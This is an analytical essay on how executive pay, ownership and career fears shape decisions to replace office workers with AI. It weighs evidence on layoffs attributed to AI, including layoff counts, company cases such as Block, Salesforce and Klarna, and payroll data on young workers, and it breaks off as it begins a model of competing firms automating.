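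Suppose a company worth $40 billion cuts 1,000 office jobs that each cost it $150,000 a year. It saves $150 million a year, or $118.5 million after corporation tax at 21%. If investors value the company at 20 times its annual earnings, the saving adds $2.37 billion to its value, or about 5.9%. A chief executive who holds $100 million of its shares gains $5.9 million.

That is close to the most she could hope for, because it assumes that the work still gets done, the replacement costs nothing and the saving lasts. Her gain falls quickly under other assumptions:

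| Assumption | Added to the company's value | Chief executive's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the whole saving permanently | $2.37 billion | $5.9 million |
| The AI that does the work costs $50 million a year | $1.58 billion | $4.0 million |
| Rivals make the same cuts, and competition removes the saving after three years | $0.36 billion | $0.9 million |

The calculation leaves out what the 1,000 people lose. If each ends up in a job that pays 15% less, they lose $22.5 million a year in total, but their loss doesn't lower the share price.

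Equity pay can reward growth as much as job cuts. If the chief executive kept all 1,000 people, gave them AI tools and won enough new business to raise profits by the same $150 million, her shares would gain the same $5.9 million. But she can order job cuts and complete them within months, whereas new business depends on finding customers. If she thinks the growth plan has a 50% chance of working, it is worth only half as much to her. She may therefore prefer to cut jobs, even if growth would be far better for staff and customers.

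Share options make risky plans more attractive to a chief executive. An option lets her buy shares later at a price fixed today, so she profits if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls.

### How investors have reacted

The $5.9 million also depends on investors believing that the savings are real, and so far they seem unconvinced. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes research that he and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere did on hundreds of announcements by American public companies over the past five years, some about investments in AI and others about layoffs because of it. The average share-price return on the layoff announcements was close to zero. The reaction was negative or negligible in more than half of the cases, although a few companies' shares jumped, including those of the payments company Block.

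The cuts may have been valuable even though the average share price reaction was zero. Share prices respond to surprises, and investors may have expected the cuts. The effect of small cuts would also be hard to detect, since cutting 50 jobs at the company in the example would add only 0.3% to its value. And a layoff can reveal bad news about the business that offsets the value of the savings.

Research by the investment bank Goldman Sachs suggests that bad news is at least part of the explanation. According to Particle News' *Goldman Sachs finds AI layoff announcements now drive stock declines*, shares fell by about 2% on average after companies presented layoffs as automation or restructuring. These companies' debt, interest costs and capital spending had been growing faster than those of others in their industries, and their profits more slowly. A 2% fall would cost the chief executive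 in the example $2 million.

Longer-term share prices are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) reports that the broadcaster CNBC tracked 23 large companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By mid-May, 13 were trading below their announcement-day price, down about 25% on average. But a fair coin tossed 23 times will land heads at least 13 times in about a third of trials, and the count doesn't account for how the rest of the market did.

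A chief executive can't rely on a quick profit from announcing AI layoffs, but she may still profit later. Companies usually make executives wait several years to receive all of their shares, and by then the savings may show up in earnings. Ma suggests that investors also press managers who have spent heavily on AI to show a return, and cutting staff is a quick way to produce one. In his data, announcements of AI investment and AI layoffs increased together. Some companies cut jobs first to free up money for AI.

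### Do executives' incentives change what workers get?

The ideal experiment would be to give randomly chosen chief executives more equity and count how many employees they replaced with AI. The closest evidence is wage data from the decades before generative AI.

Huang (2020), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Corporate Governance*, asks whether equity pay leads chief executives to pay their workers less. The theory is that managers like a quiet life, so they avoid conflict with workers by paying generous wages, mostly at shareholders' expense. A manager with enough shares bears more of that cost herself, so she becomes willing to supervise staff more closely and pay them less.

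Huang used a change in American tax law because a simple comparison of firms could mislead. A company in trouble might both hold down wages and offer its chief executive more shares to turn it around. From 1993, companies could no longer deduct more than $1 million of a top executive's salary from their taxable profits, but pay tied to performance was exempt from the limit. Many firms responded by holding salaries at or below $1 million and paying more in shares and options. To isolate the changes in equity pay caused by the tax rule, Huang used whether a chief executive's salary was near or above that limit.

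In data for 1992 to 2016, raising the ratio of executives' equity pay to salary from 1:1 to 2:1 lowered the average wage by about 4%. The effect was larger in more competitive industries. This suggests that competition and executives' incentives reinforce each other, although people debating whether AI adoption is inevitable often treat them as rival explanations.

The size of the effect is hard to take literally. If the effect continued at higher ratios of equity to salary, a company that paid its chief executive ten times as much in equity as in salary would pay wages more than 30% below those of a company with a 1:1 ratio. Firms whose chief executives earn about $1 million in salary may also differ from other firms in ways that Huang couldn't measure. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, but the finding is about wages, so it doesn't show that equity pay leads executives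 to automate jobs.

Executives' training may matter as well as their pay. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2022) examines what happened when a business graduate replaced a chief executive without a business degree. It uses data on all publicly traded American companies from 1992 to 2014 and on Danish firms with at least five employees from 1995 to 2011, and compares the firms that switched with similar firms that never had a business graduate in charge. Within five years of the appointment, wages were 6% lower in the United States and 3% lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been. Output, investment and employment didn't change significantly.

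Firms might appoint business graduates because they already intend to cut labour costs. To deal with this, Acemoglu and colleagues looked separately at cases where the previous chief executive had died or retired, since the timing of those departures depends less on how the firm is doing. They also used how hiring business graduates spread among firms of similar size in the same industry and region. Both methods gave similar results.

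When foreign demand for Danish exporters' products rose for reasons outside the firms' control, chief executives without business degrees raised wages, but those with business degrees didn't. The business graduates' firms were no better at turning the new demand into sales. In the American data, a company's stock market value rose by about 5% after it appointed a business graduate as chief executive, and business graduates also earned more than other chief executives. Investors evidently rewarded lower labour costs once they raised profits, but they generally haven't rewarded announcements of AI layoffs.

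This is strong evidence that the person in charge can change who gains without making the firm more productive. It is much weaker evidence about replacement. If the business graduates had been buying machines to replace staff, we would expect them to have cut employment and increased investment, but they did neither. The closest parallel to AI is the export boom. If AI lets 100 claims handlers settle two and a half times as many cases, a chief executive who thinks like the Danish business graduates will probably leave their pay where it is. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation could remove the extra pay some workers receive, but these executives reduced it without new technology.

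### When the same investors own rival employers

Shareholders' interests can also affect automation if the same investment funds own several companies that hire from the same pool of workers. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, start from the fact that a large employer pushes up local wages when it hires. It has to pay the higher wage to its existing staff, and so do its rivals. An ordinary employer ignores its rivals' costs. But if its main shareholders also own the rivals, they would prefer it to take those costs into account. In their model, the cost of hiring one more person is then:

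wage + (wage increase × own staff) + (weight on rival's profits × wage increase × rival's staff)

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers who cost $80,000 a year each, and hiring one more would raise the local wage by $100 a year. The hire would cost the insurer $90,000 a year, which is $80,000 for the new handler plus a $100 raise for each of the existing 100. It would also add $20,000 to the wage bill of a rival in the same city that employs 200 handlers. If the insurer's shareholders also own much of the rival, and the insurer's managers therefore give the rival's profits half the weight of their own, they will count $10,000 of that as a cost of hiring. They will then automate a handler's work if a machine can do it for less than $100,000 a year, rather than less than $90,000.

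To test this, the researchers used 53 mergers between institutional investors from 1990 to 2010. When a fund with a stake in company A merged with one that had a stake in company B, the two companies gained a common owner, for reasons unlikely to have much to do with either company's automation plans. If the two companies employed people in the same area, the affected company's chance of filing an automation patent in a given year rose by 22.7 percentage points, or about half, and its employment grew more slowly. If they had no area in common, the merger had no significant effect on patents or employment growth. This difference makes the explanation much more convincing, because most other effects of a merger between investors should have appeared in both groups.

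The study measures inventions, not how many machines or programs a company used. Its patent data come from a text classifier that matched human readers' judgments about 80% of the time and counted a hair-dye applicator as automation. The researchers found similar results for patents on production processes, which are more likely to concern a company's own operations. But most firms that use AI buy it from someone else, and remote work allows many office employers to hire well beyond their local area, so the effect on AI adoption could be much smaller.

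The finding also complicates the idea that competition forces firms to automate, because firms in this study automate more when their owners want them to compete less for workers. Regulators could influence this kind of automation by limiting a single fund's stakes in rival employers. But the study doesn't show how the owners' wishes reach chief executives, or whether the executives gain from following them.

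### AI targets in executive bonuses

Boards could also pay executives directly for using AI, but few do. *AI in Incentive Plans*, by Pat Haggerty of the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, reports that 58 of about 2,500 public companies included AI in executive incentives, based on a review of their 2026 proxy statements, which tell American shareholders how executives are paid. About seven of the 58 (12%) used a specific AI measure. By August the count had risen to 65, and about nine of those (14%) had such a measure, according to Pearl Meyer's *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (2026). Most of the others included AI in a broader goal, such as modernising the company, or in a general judgement of an executive's performance.

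Even where bonuses include a specific measure of AI use, the sums are small. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social target with a measure of AI adoption and use that counts for about 5% of the annual bonus plan. If its chief executive's target bonus were $3 million, that part would be worth $150,000, compared with the $5.9 million that successful job cuts could add to the value of the shares in the example. A specialty insurer includes AI in its goals for efficiency and the use of new technology, which directly affect executives' annual bonuses.

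Most of the targets reward executives for introducing AI, and few depend on whether it makes money. An executive could meet one by installing software that hardly anyone uses. Such targets may help explain why AI use has risen faster than measured profits, but they are far too rare to explain much of the gap. They also give executives no particular reason to dismiss people.

Ordinary bonus targets probably have more influence. Haggerty points out that companies without an AI target may expect AI's benefits to appear in profits, which already determine much of executives' pay. He also expects pay plans to give more weight to productivity per employee. Like sales per employee, this measure rises in the imaginary insurance office if the manager cuts staff or finds more customers, but not if she puts the spare hours into disputed claims. A bonus based on it would therefore encourage job cuts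 or growth rather than better service.

### Why following rivals can be the safer choice

A chief executive's largest financial interest may be keeping her job. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, half of the 604 chief executives surveyed by Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on AI, believed that keeping their jobs depended on getting AI right by 2026. The Harris Poll also found that 79% of American chief executives worried about losing their jobs over AI. Both surveys record what executives fear, which may differ from what boards do.

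This fear could lead an executive to make a change even if she expects it to lose money. Suppose all of a company's rivals are replacing staff with AI. If the company does the same, it has a 30% chance of gaining $2 billion in value and a 70% chance of losing $1 billion, compared with holding back. On average, shareholders would lose $100 million. The chief executive owns 0.25% of the company, so her share of that loss is only $250,000.

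She also expects to earn $15 million a year for another four years, or $60 million in total. If replacement works and she has refused to try it, the board will dismiss her. If it fails across the whole industry, the board will blame the technology and she will keep her job. Holding back has a 30% chance of costing her $60 million, an expected loss of $18 million. She would have to own 18% of the company for the expected loss on her shares to be as large.

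The board could change her decision by judging her on the quality of her reasoning, or by penalising expensive failures as heavily as missed opportunities. That is difficult in practice because directors can see that rivals are ahead more easily than they can see which failures the company has avoided. Directors also have to defend their decisions to shareholders, which may make them reluctant to support a chief executive who departs from industry practice.

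Economists disagree about whether equity pay makes executives more likely to copy each other. Shares might encourage them to act on their own information, because they profit from being right when others are wrong. But executives with a lot of money tied to the share price might copy their competitors for safety. In his second essay, Huang used the same tax change to compare investment by American non-financial firms, and found that more equity pay led to less copying. His data end in 2016 and cover investment in general, but they suggest that copying in AI is more likely to come from executives' fear for their jobs than from their shares. A board that replaced equity with salary to discourage AI layoffs might therefore make its chief executive more likely to copy rivals.

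Fear of dismissal explains AI adoption better than it explains replacing workers, because a chief executive could also satisfy a worried board by using AI for a new product or better customer service. Job cuts, however, give her a figure to report at the next board meeting.

### Control over staff and over the technology

Managers may also value control for its own sake, as David Noble argued about machine tools. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) argues that people's views of AI depend on their place in the hierarchy as well as their occupation. Senior staff decide which tools to buy and what to use them for. They can use AI to do their own jobs better and also to replace some of the people below them, so they may benefit either way. A junior employee with the same tool has much less say in whether it leads to a promotion, a heavier workload or a redundancy notice.

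Keum and Wang tested this with Glassdoor, a website where more than 12 million employees have anonymously listed the pros and cons of their workplaces. In their strictest comparison, between people in the same occupation at the same company in the same year, senior employees mentioned AI more often than junior employees. They also wrote about it more positively and associated it with strategy and productivity, while junior employees associated it with their skills and careers. Rank explained at least as much of the variation in how often people mentioned AI as their occupation's exposure to AI did.

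The comparison rules out many other explanations, such as companies with more senior staff also having better software. But people choose whether to write a review, and senior staff might like AI because it currently helps more with their kind of work. Keum and Wang don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their results fit a survey in which 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31% of employees said they were. Executives who misjudge their staff this badly may underestimate how replacing some of them will affect the rest.

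Executives also decide which jobs the company considers for automation, and they have little reason to start with their own. A chief executive on $15 million a year costs as much as 100 of the employees in the example. If AI could do a third of her work, the cost rule applied to claims handlers would also be a reason to pay her less or give her a larger job. Hardly anyone inside the company can propose this, and many directors are current or former executives.

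There are also legitimate reasons to automate a chief executive's job later. Automating all of it would save a tenth as much as cutting 1,000 posts, and a single bad acquisition could cost more than that saving over many years. Keum and Wang found that the link between seniority and mentions of AI was weaker in occupations that require frequent decisions, which they attribute to the limits of current AI. Reluctance and technical limits would both leave top jobs largely intact, so chief executives' failure to automate their own jobs is weak evidence about their motives.

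### Lost knowledge and morale

Job cuts can make the remaining staff less productive. Suppose the company in the example keeps 10,000 office staff, who also cost $150,000 each a year and whose work is worth about what they cost. If their productivity falls by 2%, the company loses $30 million a year, a fifth of what it saves by cutting 1,000 jobs, and a 10% fall cancels the whole saving. The company also loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why an old pricing system treats some houses near rivers differently. If it has to hire back 50 of the 1,000 as contractors at twice the cost, it spends another $15 million a year.

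Ma argues that such losses are large enough to make AI layoffs self-defeating. He and his colleagues analysed millions of Glassdoor reviews and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Comments about job security were the most critical by far, and employees' views of AI worsened sharply after their company announced AI layoffs. Firms whose employees were more positive about AI also tended to be more productive. The researchers also analysed about 10,000 earnings calls with investors. Managers were consistently optimistic about AI in these calls, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity.

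The layoffs plausibly affected morale, since morale changed after the announcements, but it is less certain that morale affected productivity. Employees at a badly run company may dislike its AI tools because the tools work poorly, and poor management would then explain both the bad reviews and the low productivity. The contrast with managers is also weaker than it looks, because if nearly all managers sound optimistic, their optimism can't explain much of the difference in performance between firms.

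Other studies of reviews suggest that employees often object to how their leaders handle AI. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders had promised more than they had delivered, compared with 7.2% at companies that concentrated on making AI work. In an analysis of more than 500,000 reviews reported by HR Dive, employees who criticised AI rated senior leaders 2.04 out of 5 on average, while those who praised it rated them 3.34. This gap was wider than the gaps for pay and work-life balance. Some of it probably has little to do with AI, because employees who already distrust their leaders may be more likely to criticise anything those leaders introduce.

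Some chief executives apparently hope that fear of losing their jobs will make employees use AI. The Work Forward cites the view that this is part of why they link layoffs to AI. It might work for a while, but an employee who expects the company to replace her once AI can do her job has a good reason not to teach it what she knows. Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow* found that layoffs of all kinds reduced satisfaction among the remaining employees, and that it had not recovered by the end of the two years examined.

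A single company can't remove this fear just by keeping its staff. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. A chief executive who wants her staff to share what they know may have to offer more than reassurance, such as a written guarantee that nobody will lose their job to AI for a set period.

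Ma treats the use of AI as settled, but replacing workers as a decision that managers can still change. In the Miami Herald interview *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, he said that "we cannot delay the AI adoption" and advised students to practise using it. His forecast of more layoffs, however, depends on managers keeping their present beliefs and strategies.

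A chief executive may never suffer from a bad decision to replace knowledge workers. The savings appear in the next year's accounts, while the effects of losing experienced staff may not show until a difficult claim goes wrong or the company runs short of people to promote. If she has sold her shares and left by then, her successor and the remaining shareholders bear the consequences. Boards could reduce the problem by making executives keep most of their shares for several years after they leave. This would discourage cuts that damage the company, but not profitable cuts that harm only the people who lose their jobs.

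## How many job cuts blamed on AI are caused by it?

A chief executive who wants to cut jobs can blame AI whether or not it will do the work. To know how many cuts AI caused, someone would have to know how many people each employer would have kept without it, and nobody can observe that.

Suppose the imaginary insurer dismisses 30 of its 100 claims handlers and says AI is the reason. Customers have been leaving, so 10 of the handlers had too little to do. New AI software does the work of another 12. The insurer cuts the last 8 to help pay for the software and spreads their cases among the people who remain. AI has replaced 12 handlers, and it has caused 20 of the 30 cuts the insurer attributes to it if we include the 8 that helped pay for the software.

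Four other explanations compete with replacement by AI in most recent layoffs:

- Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, when demand for online services soared, and have been shrinking since.
- The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When borrowing costs more, projects that take years to pay off become less attractive, and firms need fewer people to work on them.
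- Demand for what the company sells may be weak.
- The company may want the money for AI. When the software company Autodesk cut 1,350 jobs in 2025, its chief executive gave the need to "accelerate investments" in AI as one of the reasons, according to Fortune (2025).

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. The insurer does this when it blames AI for the 10 cuts it made because it lost customers.

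### What the Challenger count records

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Its researchers use public statements and government filings, HR Dive reports, and they record the reason that the employer gives. They don't verify it. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the latest counts for the United States, and CME Group (2026) gives those for May:

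| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly figures swing far too much to reflect changes in what AI can do, and a few large announcements can dominate a month. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products in November, more than in any other industry. It notes that Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The company is based in Ohio, which accounted for 15,790 of the month's cuts, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. Much of November's jump may therefore come from one plan that runs until 2030 and mostly concerns making and moving goods. The cuts at insurers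 are closer to cognitive labour. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, and Allstate gave AI as a factor in its own.

Employers have also become much more willing to cite AI. In the first half of 2025, they linked 20,000 cuts to technology but only 75 explicitly to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that employers had listed some AI cuts under "technological update". By the end of that year, the AI count had reached 54,836. AI didn't become hundreds of times better at office work in six months, so most of the increase must reflect employers' greater willingness to cite it. The early count was probably too low, but the later one may also be wrong.

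Total announced job cuts fell by 41% in the first eleven months of 2026, but more than half of the fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025 and then dropped by 92%. The total is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is adding to layoffs.

Even if AI caused every job cut blamed on it, the numbers would be small for the American labour market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has usually counted more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges a month in recent years, so the AI count for 2026 is less than 1% of the total over the same period. Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, but unemployment was only 4%, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers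 cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

### Block's 4,000 job cuts

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. He wrote to shareholders that "intelligence tools" have changed how to build and run a company (Kurtenbach, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) had reported a plan to cut up to 10% of Block's staff in an efficiency push.

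Dorsey later explained the decision on a podcast (Burleigh, 2026, *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*). He and his colleagues tried the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI over the Christmas holidays and found them much more powerful than earlier ones. They then asked how few people Block would need to keep its services running, satisfy its regulators and deliver the growth it had promised investors. They carried out the cuts within three weeks of first considering them. They kept some extra staff in case they had made mistakes, and Dorsey said they had made some.

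Block did have working AI systems. In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), Amrita Ahuja, the company's finance and operations chief, said staff had spent about 18 months using goose, an in-house agent that could draft emails and automate routine work. She said developers' productivity had risen by 40% since September, and that a model for judging lending risk had taken a fraction of the full quarter it used to take to build.

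These gains were too small to explain the cut by themselves. For 60% of the staff to do the same work, each person would have to do 67% more. A 40% gain would let Block do the same work with about 71% of its developers, and Ahuja gave no comparable figure for its other employees. Dorsey may have been expecting AI models to improve, or Block may have stopped doing some of the work.

Overhiring is the obvious alternative explanation. Block had grown from a few thousand people to about 13,000, and Dorsey accepted that it had overhired during the pandemic, although he said this explanation "misses all the complexity". Ahuja responded that gross profit per employee had risen from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026. But most of the last doubling comes from having fewer employees. If a company cuts 40% of its staff and its gross profit grows by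 18%, as Block was forecasting, gross profit per employee rises by 97% whatever the reason for the cut.

*Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Block had rehired about four people within weeks of the layoffs. One of them said managers had called the layoff a clerical error. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey told investors in August that Block was developing products faster than before. In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier and adjusted operating income rose 92%. *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to consumer lending.

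Block has managed well without the 4,000 people it cut. This counts against the prediction that it would fall apart, but it doesn't show why the company could do without them. A company will carry on with a smaller payroll whether it replaced useful staff with good software or let go of people it never needed.

### Salesforce, Amazon and Klarna

At Salesforce, which sells business software, AI was already answering customers when the number of support staff fell. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because he needed fewer of them. Salesforce had been using its own AI agents since the previous autumn, and Benioff said they handled about half of the conversations. If so, a 44% cut in staff is roughly what one would expect. But the 4,000 job cuts were not all layoffs. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds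 of people to other jobs, such as sales, and had stopped filling vacancies in support. It also sells the same agents to other companies, so Benioff was also advertising a product when he explained the cuts.

Amazon's explanation for its layoffs changed within days. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. In October Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, and its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told employees that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that Amazon needed to be leaner. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed culture, by which he meant too many layers of management. When Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, Galetti again spoke of removing layers and bureaucracy.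 Amazon was also spending more than $100 billion a year, much of it on data centres for AI, so it could use the money it saved on salaries. A researcher could count the 14,000 October cuts as AI layoffs or as an ordinary reorganisation, depending on which executive they believed.

The best-known company to change its mind is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Outside contractors employed most of Klarna's agents, so few of those 700 jobs would have appeared as layoffs at Klarna. Its own workforce fell from about 5,500 to 3,400 in two years, mainly because it stopped replacing people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting too much weight on cost had lowered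 the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people to work flexible hours from home so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna's return to human agents was a small retreat, though critics of AI layoffs often describe it as a full one. The company began with a pilot and looked for new recruits rather than calling back its former agents. It also kept the assistant, and later estimated that the software did the work of more than 800 agents. The assistant could evidently handle most of the chats, but Klarna misjudged the rest, where customers wanted a person.

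### How much of it is AI washing?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a summit in India in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing" and also some real displacement, but that he didn't know the proportions. OpenAI gains if employers believe its products can do people's work, but it also has a reason to avoid blame for layoffs, so it is hard to tell which way his interests would bias him.

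The management professor Peter Cappelli advises people to read the announcements closely. He told Fortune (2026) that the headline may credit AI, but companies often say only that they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping", he said, and he thinks they say it because they believe investors want to hear it. The survey in which about nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on productivity also supports the sceptics. If AI hadn't noticeably raised sales per employee at most firms by January 2026, it can't have replaced many of their employees by then. This argument is weaker for later cuts, because the models that impressed Dorsey had only just appeared.

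Companies also have reasons to play down AI's role in job cuts. An employer that admits to replacing people with software may anger customers, remaining staff and politicians, whereas hardly anyone objects to removing layers of management. Many firms can replace people without announcing anything. If a tenth of an insurer's claims handlers leave each year, it can cut their number by about a fifth in two years by not replacing them. No layoff count would include those jobs, though the people who would have filled them would still be looking for work.

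Employers' statements therefore overstate AI's role in some job cuts and understate it in others, and there is no good reason to think the errors cancel out. Payroll records avoid this problem because they show who has a job, whatever the employer says.

### Young workers in American payroll data

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compared how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

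The researchers found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

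The gap came from hiring. Young people in exposed occupations didn't leave their jobs or lose them more often than before, and the rate at which they did so fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. If AI is behind the gap, its main effect so far has been on people whom employers never took on, and announcements of layoffs are the wrong place to look for it. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues do mention suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates.)

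How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand over tasks. There was no such pattern where users mostly work with the model, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce this difference.

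The evidence counts against several of the rival explanations. The gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out technology firms, so overhiring in that industry is an unlikely cause. It also hardly changes when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, although their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and may work better for factories than for offices.

Education is a more serious problem. In one regression, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points. In a slightly different sample it shrinks to 6 points, which chance could explain. The data can't show whether something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or whether education is part of how AI affects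 them, because language models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach.

Occupations exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the relative employment of young people in these jobs has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in 2020, and that the first 13 points reversed the boom while the other 17 came later.

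The sample may exaggerate the gap too. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, and the true gap could be zero. The same comparison in the ADP data gives 13.2 points, perhaps partly because ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern and have not estimated what AI caused. It is reasonable to think AI explains some of the gap, especially as the gap has kept widening, but 19% is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate.

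### France, Canada and call centres

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. The American pattern is similar, and France has different labour laws and a different technology industry, so a purely American cause is less likely. But the hiring result is still a correlation, and exposed occupations have other things in common that could explain it.

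Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which a weak economy or a surge in young job seekers would explain but AI would not. AI may still have added a little to a decline that had other causes.

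Call centres are a better place to look for replacement, because chatbots do much the same work as the agents. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. It began in rich countries, which fits the task-based model's prediction that software will replace the most expensive agents first. Moving the work abroad can't be the whole explanation, since that would leave the world total roughly unchanged. But companies have been steering customers towards websites and apps for years, and Revelio's figures don't measure how many calls that prevented.

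The losses are still modest and not universal. The Philippine industry association says contact centres and related firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the agents who left their jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay, a loss that job counts do not capture.

### The fall in labour's share of income

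Workers can also get a smaller share of the economy's income without losing their jobs. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The share is on course to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929.

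This fits the claim that the gains from AI go mainly to owners, but it is poor evidence that AI is replacing people. Labour's share of income had been falling for decades before generative AI. Profits from the AI boom can also reduce it, even if no employer automates any work. If workers earn $50 of a total income of $100, and a chipmaker's extra profits raise the total to $101, labour's share falls from 50% to 49.5% even though nobody earns less.

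### What the timing of cuts reveals about motive

If a company cuts staff before its AI can do their work, no rival can yet be undercutting it by using AI for the same work. The decision then rests on a forecast, a wish to save money or a fear of looking slow, and another chief executive could have waited. Dorsey more or less said that nothing was forcing him to cut jobs at Block in February 2026. He wanted to make the cuts early rather than later "with our backs against a wall". He may have been right about where the technology was heading, and Block's results have given him no reason to regret the decision.

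Salesforce's support cuts fit either view. Once software handles half of the conversations, an executive who prefers a smaller payroll will cut support staff, and so will one who would like to keep them but expects competitors to use the savings to lower prices. Both would stop filling vacancies and give the same reason. To tell them apart, one would have to find a company that had equally good software but kept its support staff, and see whether it lost customers.

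## Can one firm hold back when its rivals automate?

A company that keeps its support staff while its rivals automate has higher costs than they do. It may also lose sales, because the people its rivals dismiss have less money to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this lost spending in *The AI Layoff Trap* and conclude that competing firms will automate more than is good for their own profits, even if they all foresee the harm.

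If the model is right, firms can freely make choices that together lead to an outcome none of them controls. In the model, each firm decides only how much of its own work to automate, but its sales depend on what all the firms decide.

### How the trap works

In a hypothetical industry of *N* identical firms, each firm can pay a person a wage to do a given task or pay less for AI that does it equally well. The difference is the firm's saving, *s*.

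A worker who loses her job to AI finds some other income, from new work or benefits, which replaces part of her old wage. She used to spend a share of her pay on the industry's own products, and now she buys fewer of them. For each automated task, the industry loses sales of:

- *l* = wage × share of the wage she fails to replace × share of income she spends on the industry's products

The firms divide the customers equally. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, *s*, but loses only *l*/*N* in sales, and its rivals lose the rest of *l*.

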